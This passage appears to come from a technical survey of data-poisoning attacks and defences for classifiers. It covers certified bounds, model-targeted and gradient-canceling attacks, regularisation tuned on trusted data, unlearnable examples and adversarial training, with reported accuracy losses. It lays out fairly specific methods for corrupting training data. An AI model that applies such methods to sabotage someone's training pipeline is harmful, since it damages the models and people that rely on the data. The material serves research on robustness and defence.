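The bound is tight only if the learner ends up fitting the poison, as it did on two image tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 and distinguishing dogs from fish. The filter used the true centre of each class and removed points too far from it. With 30% poison, no attack Steinhardt and colleagues tried pushed the test error above 4%, and the bound for dogs and fish was 10%. Label flips were too weak, and gradient ascent on the test loss got stuck at poor local solutions. The candidate attack did best, and in the digit task most of its points clustered around one spot on the edge of the permitted set.

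IMDB film reviews, represented by which of 89,527 words they contain, were much easier to attack. Only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% against the same kind of filter. Most of the words are irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so they enlarge the set of points the filter permits without helping to separate the classes. The gap between the bound and the attack was also wide, partly because word features must be whole numbers and the computation had to round.

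When the filter estimates the class centres from poisoned data, the set of points it permits depends on the attack, and the regret argument no longer guarantees that the bound matches what the attack achieves. With this filter, the error on the dog and fish images rose from 1% to 22% at 30% poison. The poisoned points pulled a class centre towards them, which tilted the filter's limits until the points fell inside. At 5% poison or less, the computed bounds still showed that both image tasks were safe.

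These certificates apply to a deployed model only if the clean training loss also approximates the test loss and the filter does not remove important clean points. Computing them requires a clean dataset, so a developer can use them to compare defences at the design stage but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown origin.

### Aiming at a chosen model

A different approach splits the attacker's problem in two. The attacker first picks the weights it would like the learner to have, then looks for data that produce them. Once the target weights $w_T$ are fixed, the optimality condition contains only the poisoned points as unknowns:

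$$\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{poison}}\nabla_w\ell(w_T;x_k,y_k)=-\nabla L_c(w_T)-2\lambda w_T .$$

The gradient of the loss on the poison must cancel the combined gradient of the clean-data loss and the penalty at the target model. The attacker can check this without training anything.

The idea is older than the certificates. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) report in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that in 2015 Mei and Zhu looked for the smallest change to a training set that would make a learner arrive at chosen weights. Mei and Zhu tested this for logistic regression on one spam dataset with artificial targets.

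Koh and colleagues chose "decoy" weights with high test error but low training error, so that high loss would not reveal the poisoned points. They also proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, poison concentrated at two distinct locations can do as much harm as poison spread over many. This reduces the search to two points, and tight clusters also evade filters that look for isolated examples. With 3% poison, their attacks raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam collection and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, despite five common kinds of filter. Earlier attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against them. The theorem allows fractional copies of a point, as Costa and colleagues note, so it does not carry over directly to an attacker with a fixed whole number of points in each class.

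Suya and colleagues added guarantees in 2021. Their attack provably approaches any attainable target as the number of poisoned points grows, and they derived a lower limit on how many points a target requires. A crude limit of this kind follows from the equation above. If features lie between 0 and 1, a logistic example in $d$ dimensions contributes a gradient of length at most $\sqrt d$, so reaching $w_T$ takes at least

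$$\frac{\|\nabla L_c(w_T)+2\lambda w_T\|}{\sqrt d}$$

points. The penalty term grows with the size of the target. Ridge therefore makes large weights costly to reach, but it puts no price on $w_T=0$, a useless model that gives every input a probability of one half.

### Searching for the worst attack

A target that is easy to reach is not necessarily the most harmful one. In November 2026, Costa and colleagues tried to find the worst attack on logistic regression and prove that no other is worse.

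Their first step removes most of the non-convexity. Write $\theta_i=s_iw^\top x_i$, with $s_i=1$ for label 0 and $s_i=-1$ for label 1, so that the loss on each example is $\phi(\theta_i)=\log(1+e^{\theta_i})$. The optimality condition contains the slopes $\phi'(\theta_i)$, which bend in both directions. Costa and colleagues replace each slope with a free number $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and then force it to take the right value. They use the quantity

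$$\phi(\theta_i)+\phi^*(\alpha_i)-\alpha_i\theta_i\ge0,\qquad \phi^*(\alpha)=\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha),$$

which is zero exactly when $\alpha_i=\phi'(\theta_i)$. Requiring the sum of these quantities to be at most zero makes every one of them zero. The products $\alpha_i\theta_i$ would spoil the convexity of that requirement, but multiplying the optimality condition by $w$ shows that they add up to $-2\lambda\|w\|^2$. The requirement becomes

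$$\sum_i\big[\phi(\theta_i)+\phi^*(\alpha_i)\big]+2\lambda\|w\|^2\le0,$$

which is convex. The same substitution makes the attacker's objective concave, as a maximisation needs. Treating each product $h_k=\alpha_kx_k$ as a single unknown makes the optimality condition linear. All the remaining difficulty sits in one equation per poisoned point, $\alpha_k\theta_k=s_kw^\top h_k$.

A global solver handles such products by cutting the range of each variable into pieces, bounding the products on each piece by flat surfaces, and discarding pieces that cannot contain a better attack. The ranges must be finite, and the ridge penalty ensures that they are. Convexity implies that $2\lambda\|w^*\|^2$ is less than $(n+q)\log 2$, the learner's loss at $w=0$. Because the learner could always choose $w=0$, the clean loss after poisoning cannot exceed $(n+q)\log 2$ either, which limits the damage without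 needing a solver. Costa and colleagues use a slightly tighter version.

The experiments used eight datasets, with $\lambda=1$ and 30% of each dataset for training. The attacker chose the features of the poisoned points, whose labels alternated between the classes. The accuracy columns show averages over five random splits, using attacks found by a local solver with five random starts. The last two columns show the gap between the proven upper bound on the clean loss and the clean loss under the best attack found, after an hour of global search on one split with 5% poison.

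| Dataset | Accuracy lost, 5% poison (points) | Accuracy lost, 20% poison (points) | Gap, direct form | Gap, reformulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 | 227.1% | 62.0% |
| Smarket (stock index direction) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.5 | 66.4% | 23.1% |
| OJ (brand of orange juice) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 55.3% | 19.9% |
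| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 28.7 | 42.9% | 18.5% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 45.6% | 18.3% |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Smarket shows little damage because the clean model has little accuracy to lose, predicting the market's direction correctly only 51.2% of the time. On Spambase, 5% poison lowers accuracy almost as much as 20% does, but the average clean loss keeps rising with the budget, from about 908 to 998. For comparison, a model that gives every email a probability of one half would have a loss of 957.

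Differences between the datasets are weak evidence of which kinds of data are most vulnerable. The learner sums its losses instead of averaging them, so $\lambda=1$ amounts to a penalty about 20 times weaker on Spambase, with 1,380 clean training emails, than on fgl, with 64 pieces of glass. Costa and colleagues give the same warning about scaling and regularisation, and offer their explanations for the differences only as hypotheses.

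The local solver found attacks in less than a second on average, except on Spambase, where it took up to about 68 seconds. Costa and colleagues also ran two versions of each formulation on every dataset and budget, 128 runs in all, but none proved within an hour that its attack was the best possible. For the reformulated problem, the gap between the best attack found and the upper bound on the loss ranged from 4.2% to 78.3% across all budgets. On Biopsy at 5% poison, the worst possible clean loss is between 45.6 and 73.8.

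The reformulation still clearly improves on the direct version, in which the solver never improved on the limit that needs no search. It narrowed the direct version's gap between attack and limit by a median factor of 1.6 and at most 4.35, though the benefit faded as the poisoning budget grew. The method contributed less to the two smallest gaps, on Smarket and Spambase, because there was little room between attack and limit. Smarket's model is near chance before any attack, and the Spambase attack already brings the loss close to its ceiling.

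The reported limits are also not quite proven, because the solver could not evaluate logarithms near zero and Costa and colleagues had to exclude extreme values of $\alpha$. But the poisoned points could take values that no real email or biopsy would have, so an attacker restricted to realistic data may do less harm.

### Ridge strength learned under attack

All these attacks face a penalty fixed in advance. A learner that watches its performance on data it trusts would adjust the penalty as poison arrives. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, add this adjustment to the game. Let $V$ be a small set of trusted examples and $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2$ the penalty. The learner's strength $\rho$ and the attacker's points now both act on the loss on $V$:

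$$\min_{\rho}\max_{D_p}\;L(V,w^*)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*\in\arg\min_w\;L(D_c\cup D_p,w)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

Differentiating the optimality condition with respect to $\rho$ shows how the weights respond, and hence

$$\frac{dL(V,w^*)}{d\rho}=-\nabla_wL(V,w^*)^\top H^{-1}w^*,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the penalised training loss. The learner raises $\rho$ when shrinking the weights would improve its results on trusted data.

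In the previous section's stream of measurements, a fixed penalty reduced the error when poison raised the weight, but increased the error when poison lowered the weight. A learner that tunes the penalty on trusted data can avoid this increase by setting $\rho$ to zero, but the damage from the poison remains. In the experiments of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, poison did enlarge the weights of models without a penalty.

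They trained logistic regression and small neural networks with two hidden layers on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%, and the trusted set had 500 or 1,000 images. They computed gradients without inverting a Hessian by running training for a fixed number of steps and differentiating backwards through those steps, a method that also works for neural networks.

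No fixed penalty strength did well at every level of poisoning. Without a penalty, or with one chosen by cross-validation on clean data, the logistic model's error rose steeply as poison increased. A very large penalty kept the increase moderate but gave a higher error when there was no attack. With the learned penalty strength, the error matched the unpenalised model's on clean data and approached the heavily penalised model's under strong attack. The learned strength rose with the share of poison and then levelled off.

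The 2023 article plots the errors as curves, but an earlier version, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020), gives some figures for a network trained on 512 examples to distinguish dogs from fish. With a very weak penalty, the network's error climbed to 12% at 16.6% poison. With learned penalty strengths, the error rose moderately and stopped rising at about 10% poison.

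More damaging attacks may exist. The formula has the learner commit to $\rho$ first, but in the computation both players take gradient steps together, which leads at best to a local saddle point. The attacker also adds its points in batches and cannot revise earlier batches. Part of the levelling-off could therefore occur because the attacker has stopped finding improvements.

When each layer of the network had its own regularisation strength, the second hidden layer and the output layer ended up most regularised, while the first hidden layer's strength rose more slowly. The difference faded under heavy poison, and on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 the first hidden layer's strength began to rise faster from about 20% poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the later layers may be more vulnerable. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the penalties the learner chose, not the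 damage in each layer. Separate strengths also gave almost no improvement in test error over a single one.

With learned strengths, a smaller trusted set gave a higher test error on CIFAR-10 but a lower one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attacker in these tests knows the trusted data and optimises against them, so with a small set it partly fits the quirks of those few examples.

### Why regularised feature selection looked so fragile

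In 2015, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues had been more pessimistic about classifiers that use a penalty to decide which features matter, including ridge and the $L_1$ penalty. The $L_1$ penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero. They found that an attacker could largely control which features these methods selected and substantially raise the error. Ridge was only slightly more robust than the others.

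The two sets of results agree when the learner is the same. Xiao and colleagues kept the regularization penalty constant regardless of how much poison the attacker added. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also fixed the penalty, at a strength chosen on clean data, their logistic models were very vulnerable too. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), they call the earlier view overly pessimistic and advise organisations to readjust such settings regularly.

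Readjusting the penalty only works with trusted data, however. Ordinary cross-validation splits the training set into parts and tests on each in turn, so after an attack every part contains poison and the learner chooses a penalty that favors the attacker. When tuned on trusted data, the $L_1$ penalty reduced the damage about as much as ridge did, although it lacks the stability that the leverage bound relies on. This suggests that much of the protection comes from the trusted examples. A useful further test would compare the tuned models with one trained on the trusted set alone, since 500 clean images may be enough to train a model to tell a 0 from an 8.

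The finding about features also partly holds. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the most heavily weighted features before and after poisoning and found that the overlap shrank as poison increased, with or without a penalty. The learned penalty strength generally preserved more of these features than no penalty but fewer than a very large penalty, because the learner tuned it for low error rather than stable features. An attacker can therefore change which features a model relies on even when the model keeps most of its accuracy.

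The warning from Koh and colleagues concerns a different learner, which filters its data first and has no trusted set for tuning the penalty. Filtering removes distant points, the ones whose leverage a ridge penalty limits best. The remaining poison is hard to distinguish from clean data, and a strong penalty gives the learner less freedom to fit the two separately.

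## Experiments with poisoned neural networks

With a convex loss and a ridge penalty, the dataset alone determines the trained weights. A neural network has many sets of weights that fit the same data about equally well, and the set it ends up with depends on the initial weights and how long training runs. An attacker therefore has to predict the course of training as well as the minimum of the loss.

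Even in a model with two weights, the effect of poisoned data can depend on where training starts. Suppose the learner predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a real feature and $x_2$ is a mark that the attacker adds to the training data. The only training example is $(1,3)$ with label 1, and clean test inputs look like $(1,0)$, for which the model predicts $w_1$. Every pair of weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$ fits the training example perfectly. Gradient descent from zero reaches $(0.1,0.3)$, so the model predicts 0.1 for a clean input. A learner whose earlier training on similar data left the weights at $(0.8,0)$ reaches $(0.82,0.06)$ and predicts 0.82. A ridge penalty makes the minimum unique and close to $(0.1,0.3)$, but gradient descent may take a long time to reach it. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a step size of 0.1, the second learner fits the example in one step and then needs about 690 more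 steps to move halfway to that minimum.

The loss in this example is flat in one direction but still convex. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that estimates based on the total gradient are no longer guaranteed to be correct when the loss is not convex.

### The total-gradient attack

Lu and colleagues used the total gradient on networks anyway in their 2022 experiments. The attacker controlled a second network that turned clean training images into poisoned ones without changing their labels. The attacker took one total-gradient step, then the learner took 20 ordinary steps on the mixed clean and poisoned data, and they repeated this for 200 passes. Lu and colleagues then discarded the learner, trained a new one from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, and tested it on clean images. The table shows the accuracy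 lost, in percentage points, with a poisoning budget of 3%.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Best earlier attack | Total gradient, attacker leads | Total gradient, learner leads | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 | 1.50 | 1.06 | −0.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.47 | −0.42 |
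| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 1.13 | 4.29 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 2.05 | 5.54 | – | – |

The earlier attacks had looked stronger partly because researchers had tested them on small training sets, sometimes of only 1,000 images. At a constant 3% budget, larger training sets were harder to poison. The earlier attacks were also slow. The best of them took 2,153 hours on the MNIST convolutional network, compared with 75 hours for the total-gradient attack. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less informative because the earlier method used there was designed for targeted attacks.

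The zero-sum attacker did almost no damage, for the reason given in the first section. Its two figures for networks are identical to those the same paper lists for an older zero-sum attack, so they may not come from a separate experiment.

Reversing the order of moves weakened the attack on all three MNIST models. Lu and colleagues conclude that a learner is more robust if it moves first. The formal game is little help in interpreting this result, because once the weights are fixed, every dataset is equally good for the attacker. If the researchers used their normal test here too, the learner still trained last, on data that had already been poisoned. The result would then show only that poison works less well when it is computed for the wrong order of moves.

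### Whether the attack reached an equilibrium

The poison still worked on learners trained from scratch, so its effect does not depend on the weights that the attacker faced during the search. Retraining also puts the learner close to a best reply, which is one of the two requirements for a Stackelberg equilibrium. The other is that no other poison within the budget would do more harm, and this requirement fails in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Logistic regression lost 3.22 points to poison computed against the convolutional network, more than the 2.79 points it lost to poison computed against logistic regression itself.

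The damage also depended on details of the search that would not matter if the attacker had found its best choice. The three-layer network lost 1.50 points in the standard setting, 1.01 when both players took one step per round, and 1.71 when the attacker took 20 steps to the learner's one, which required ten times as much computation as the standard setting. Resetting the learner to its clean weights before each of its updates reduced the damage in the standard setting to 1.27 points. The attack did best against a slow learner, although the theorems on time-scale separation indicate that the follower should be the faster player. Those theorems assume a leader who uses plain gradients, whereas the total gradient already accounts for the learner's reply.

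### Which weights a budget can reach

Poisoning the data did much less damage than overwriting the weights directly. The total-gradient attack changed the weights of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their length, but accuracy fell by only 1.11 points. Overwriting the weights reduced accuracy by 24.78 points with a change of only 50%. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore asked which harmful weights an attacker can reach through data alone.

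As with the convex models in the previous section, the poison must cancel the gradient of the clean data at the target weights $w$. For networks, Lu and colleagues require only that the total gradient of the training loss be zero there, not that $w$ be a minimum. Let $g$ be the average gradient over the clean data, $g_p$ the average over the poison and $\varepsilon$ the budget, so that $g+\varepsilon g_p=0$. For logistic regression with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, write $z$ for the input times the label and $t=w^\top z$ for the margin. A single poisoned example then contributes

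$$w^\top g_p=-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}},$$

which never falls below $-0.28$, its value at $t\approx1.28$. Examples that the target model fits with great confidence have almost no gradient, and examples that it gets wrong push in the opposite direction. The attacker can therefore reach $w$ only if

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\tau=\frac{w^\top g}{0.28}.$$

If $w^\top g$ is negative, this sets no limit. Regression with squared error has no such threshold either, because the slope of the squared error is unbounded in both directions. An attacker who can choose any inputs and labels can therefore reach any target with any positive budget.

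The threshold limits access to particular weights but does not by itself limit the damage. If every honest example has $z=1$, the weights $w=-1$ and $w=-0.1$ both misclassify all of them. Reaching $w=-1$ takes 2.6 times as much poison as there is honest data, while reaching $w=-0.1$ takes poison equal to only 19% of the honest data, placed at $z\approx-12.8$. Restricting the poisoned inputs can raise the required budget several times over. If they may be no larger than honest ones, reaching $w=-0.1$ takes poison equal to 111% of the honest data.

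For networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it uses only the gradient of the last layer. Lu and colleagues calculate their reported threshold for networks with the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. The valid threshold for ten classes is about four times lower, so the reported threshold is not a proven limit.

They then built an attack, called gradient canceling, that aims at the directly overwritten weights. These are the accuracy losses after retraining, in percentage points:

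| Data and model | Total gradient, 3% | Canceling, 3% | Canceling, 10% | Canceling, 100% | Target weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

The reported thresholds for these targets are between 98% and 129%, far above the 3% budget. The attack did not reach its targets, but it did 2.5 to 8.6 times as much damage as the total-gradient attack with the same budget, so the 2022 poison was well short of the attacker's best choice.

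Much of this extra damage came from images with impossible pixel values. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss on the MNIST convolutional network at 3% poison fell from 9.55 points to 5.87. A filter that removes examples with unusual gradients reduced it further, to 4.36.

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) adapts the threshold to attacks on a single test input. It obtains target weights without any poisoning, by moving the clean weights along the gradient of the loss for that input with the attacker's desired label. The distance to those weights and the budget they require indicate how hard the input is to attack.

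### Differentiating through the whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues calculate exactly how the final validation loss depends on each poisoned pixel, without approximating the learner's response. They differentiate backwards through the training steps, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did for smaller networks. To save memory, they store only some of the intermediate states and recompute the others.

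In ordinary training runs, the outcome did not vary smoothly with the data, so these exact derivatives were often infinite and generally useless for improving the poison. The researchers therefore modified the learner, for instance by replacing one kind of pooling layer and scaling down the network's output. These changes made the outcome vary more smoothly but slightly reduced accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues let an attacker control 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) but required pixel values to stay valid. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% in networks trained from new random weights. Under the same pixel restriction, gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker cannot normally choose a learner that is easy to differentiate, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained a standard version of the network on the poisoned data, and its accuracy fell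 from 92.8% to 82.6%.

The comparison with earlier attacks is inexact because Engstrom and colleagues' attacker may also adjust the labels, and even spread one label over several classes, whereas Lu and colleagues left labels unchanged. But the drop of 14 points is more than five times the budget, a ratio that Lu and colleagues hoped for in 2022 but did not achieve. The drop is only a lower limit on the damage the best attack could do.

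### Unlearnable examples

A data owner who alters the whole training set before publishing it can do far more damage with far smaller changes. Most experiments let the owner shift each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, a change people can hardly see.

In error-minimising noise, one of the best-known methods, both players *minimise* the same training loss. The owner adds a perturbation that makes each image easier to classify, and the network learns the perturbation instead of the content. Like the mark in the two-weight example, the perturbation is absent from clean test images, so the network fails on them.

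The effect depends on adding the noise to nearly all the training data. When Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the noise on every image, it reached 19.93% accuracy. With the noise on 80% of the images it reached 86.85%, and with 60% it reached 91.90%, against 94.95% on clean data. The perturbed images may have helped the learner little even in these mixtures, since the clean images alone could account for much of the accuracy.

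Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, treat the problem as a Stackelberg game with the owner as leader. Let $A$ be the perturbation of the training set and $L(A,w)$ the learner's loss on the perturbed data. Since training rarely finds an exact minimum, the learner may choose any weights whose loss is within $\eta$ of the best:

$$\mathrm{BR}_\eta(A)=\big\{w:\;L(A,w)<\min_{w'}L(A,w')+\eta\big\}.$$

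The owner judges each perturbation by the reply that is worst for the owner, meaning the one with the lowest loss on clean data:

$$\max_A\;\inf_{w\in \mathrm{BR}_\eta(A)}\;L_{\text{clean}}(w).$$

Liu and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium if the weights come from a compact set and both losses are continuous. They don't need convexity, because the learner only responds to a finished dataset and the proof needs no fixed point.

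The proof relies mainly on the tolerance $\eta$. Because the inequality is strict, weights that are good enough for one perturbation are also good enough for any perturbation close to it. So when a sequence of perturbations approaches a limit, every reply available to the learner at the limit was already available shortly before it. The owner's payoff at the limit is therefore at least as high as the payoffs leading up to it, and a function with this property has a maximum on a compact set. If the learner always chose exactly optimal weights, two replies could tie at the limit and give the learner a harmless option that it lacked before. The owner would then want to keep approaching the limit without reaching it.

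The theorem does not show that the equilibrium protects the data. A large network trained on both clean and perturbed images can usually classify both correctly. The weights of such a network are also a near-best reply to the perturbed data alone, so the owner has to allow for them, and the guaranteed damage in the formal game may be close to zero. In practice the protection comes from gradient descent, which starts from random weights and tends to find weights that rely on the perturbation.

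To compute a solution, Liu and colleagues replace the best reply with the result of ten gradient steps, which avoids second derivatives. They also change the owner's objective, because the usual classification loss has no upper limit and its gradients diverged during the search. The new loss is bounded, and it is highest when the network assigns zero probability to the correct class and equal probability to all the others.

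A ResNet-18 trained on images perturbed by the game-based method reached 13.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.35% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.36% and 70.59% when trained on clean images. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy further, to 10.16% and 1.90%, so there is little reason to think that the computed solution is the strongest possible attack. However, the game-based method kept accuracy low throughout training. With the other methods, accuracy peaked early, so a learner who stopped at the peak would have had a better model. The game-based perturbations also worked on four other network designs, which reached between 12.97% and 14.68% accuracy.

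### Learners who change their training method

The owner publishes the images once, and the learner can choose a training method afterwards or wait for a better one. Lu and colleagues mention a criticism by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that such protection gives "a false sense of security". Liu and colleagues' own tests support this criticism, since adversarial training with perturbations of up to 4/255 restored accuracy to 76.96%.

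Starting from a pretrained network can be enough. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned networks that had already trained on ImageNet and compared them with networks trained from scratch. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, where BAIT is Li and colleagues' own method:

| Network | Clean data, pretrained | Liu and colleagues' method, from scratch | Liu and colleagues' method, pretrained | BAIT, pretrained |
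|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 13.25% | 23.17% | 14.40% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.48% | 12.97% | 71.42% | 14.82% |
| VGG-11 | 88.39% | 23.89% | 45.77% | 22.14% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.17% | 13.71% | 72.31% | 20.32% |

Three of the figures for networks trained from scratch exactly match those of Liu and colleagues and may come from their paper. Pretraining helped least on ResNet-18, and the reason is unclear. Error-minimising noise also lost much of its effect on the four pretrained networks, which reached accuracies between 57.54% and 80.90%.

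Pretraining changes only the network's starting point, not its design or the training loss. Like the learner who began at $(0.8,0)$, a pretrained network already responds to real features and can fit the perturbed images without relying on the perturbation. As Li and colleagues replaced more of a ResNet-18's pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on clean images fell steadily. This suggests the protection failed because of what the network had already learned, not merely because fine-tuning is gentler than full training.

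Compressing the images removes some of the perturbation. On the pretrained ResNet-18, JPEG compression at quality 90 raised accuracy under Liu and colleagues' method from 23.17% to 60.94%, while reducing accuracy on clean data by only about 1.5 points. At quality 10, the protected images gave 72.88% accuracy and clean ones 73.95%, but compression this strong visibly damages the pictures.

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that existing methods for making data unlearnable fail against models trained on several tasks at once. This is probably because a perturbation tied to one task's labels offers no shortcut for the other tasks.

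Owners can prepare for some of these responses. BAIT computes its perturbations against a pretrained network and links each one to a wrong class, so that the perturbation overrides what the network already recognises. It kept accuracy at or below 22.14% on all four pretrained networks. On ResNet-18, accuracy was still only 27.48% with JPEG compression at quality 20, but rose to 68.08% at quality 10.

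Papers on other new methods report similar gains against known defences. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) describes how researchers broke the early methods with adversarial training, designed perturbations that survived it, and then broke those with image compression and with generative models that clean the images. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents a method that spreads the perturbation over all spatial frequencies, from broad patterns to fine detail. It reports that accuracy is often close to random guessing under data augmentation and adversarial training, and lower than with rival methods under three defences designed to remove such perturbations.

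Protection remains weaker when the learner's method varies. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), the new method limited a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 to 12.34% accuracy, but the average across training methods was 28.94%. Several earlier methods averaged between 41% and 55%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) aims for a mathematical guarantee, but adversarial training on its images produced a model with 74.5% accuracy. The paper calls this model largely unusable because it is 21.5% less accurate than one trained on the original data, but its accuracy shows that it learned from the images.

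## Adversarial training as the same game and as a defence

A learner can prepare for an attacker by simulating one. In adversarial training, it looks for a small change to each training input that raises the loss, then updates its weights on the changed inputs with their original labels. If $r$ limits the size of each change, the learner solves

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}\;\ell(w;x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

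Adversarial training is a zero-sum game on one joint loss, in which the learner controls the weights and a simulated attacker controls the inputs. The earlier conditions for local stability therefore apply.

The simulated attacker has access to the current weights and tries to raise the loss on the input it is changing, so it needs only the plain gradient $\nabla_x\ell$. A poisoner chooses data before the final weights exist and wants to change the model's behaviour on *other* inputs, so it needs the total gradient. Researchers designed adversarial training to defend against evasion, but it can also help against poisoning. Many poisoning attacks need the model to respond strongly to a small mark, and adversarial training weakens such responses.

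### The link to gradient penalties

Let $g=\nabla_x\ell$ be the slope of the loss at a training input. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta^\top g$, which is largest when $\delta$ has length $r$ and points along $g$. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell(w;x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;\ell(w;x,y)+r\|g\| .$$

To first order, adversarial training therefore penalises the length of the input gradient. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the sum of the absolute derivatives replaces the length.

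Granziol tested the input-gradient penalty $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|g\|^2$ against backdoors. A small reduction in $\|g\|$ lowers the penalty by $r$ per unit under adversarial training and by $\kappa\|g\|$ per unit under the squared penalty, so the squared penalty gives the learner more reason to reduce large gradients than small ones. Suppose one of ten examples has $\|g\| = 10$ and the rest have $\|g\| = 0$. The total penalty under adversarial training is $10r$, the same as if all ten had $\|g\| = 1$. The squared penalty totals $50\kappa$ in the first case and $5\kappa$ in the second. Granziol prefers the squared penalty because it splits into separate contributions from each input direction, which makes its effect on a poisoned direction easier to analyse.

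The approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss. For a one-weight model with squared error, the exact worst case is

$$\tfrac12\big(|wx-y|+r|w|\big)^2=\tfrac12(wx-y)^2+r\,|w|\,|wx-y|+\tfrac12r^2w^2 .$$

The middle term is $r\|g\|$. The last term is a ridge penalty of strength $r^2$, and it remains even when the model fits the example perfectly and the slope of the loss is zero.

That term changes the result in the earlier example of a single poisoned input $x=1$ with label 1. With the squared gradient penalty, the best weight was $w=1$ for every $\kappa$, so the poison had its full effect. Under adversarial training, the worst-case loss for $w$ between 0 and 1 is $\tfrac12\big(1-(1-r)w\big)^2$. The best weight is still 1 if $r<1$, but it drops to 0 if $r>1$. In this model, adversarial training gives complete protection once the radius exceeds the size of the poisoned input, and none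 below that.

### When alternating play misses the equilibrium

Training can fail to find the protected solution even when the radius is large enough. In the same example with $r=2$, the attacker can place the input anywhere between $-1$ and $3$. The players take turns, each making the best response to the other's last move. If $w=\tfrac13$, the attacker chooses $x=-1$, and the learner refits with $w=-1$. The attacker then switches to $x=3$, the learner refits with $w=\tfrac13$, and the cycle repeats.

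The game has an equilibrium at $w=0$ and $x=0$. The attacker cannot gain because a model with zero weight ignores the input, and the learner cannot gain because every weight is equally good when the input is zero. A slight ridge penalty makes $w=0$ the learner's only best reply to $x=0$. But the attacker has no reason to choose $x=0$ while the weight is nonzero, so alternating play never reaches this equilibrium.

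In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove that the same thing happens in linear classifiers with many features. They assume that each feature has opposite means in the two classes and that the features are independent given the class. They call a feature non-robust if its mean is no larger than the attacker's radius, so that the attacker can cancel or reverse the feature's average relation to the label. If the learner gives such a feature a positive weight, the attacker does so, and the refitted weight is zero or negative. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough ridge penalty, the weights never converge.

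A Nash equilibrium nevertheless exists, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all non-robust features. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts those features until their means are exactly zero, a smaller change than the worst-case one that adversarial training computes.

For linear models, the learner can avoid the cycle by directly minimising a loss that includes the formula for the worst-case change. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with alternating training on synthetic data with one robust feature, which was correct 70% of the time, and many weak non-robust ones. Alternating training gave 100% accuracy on ordinary inputs but 0% under attack, while direct minimisation gave 70% on both. When they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with alternating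 training.

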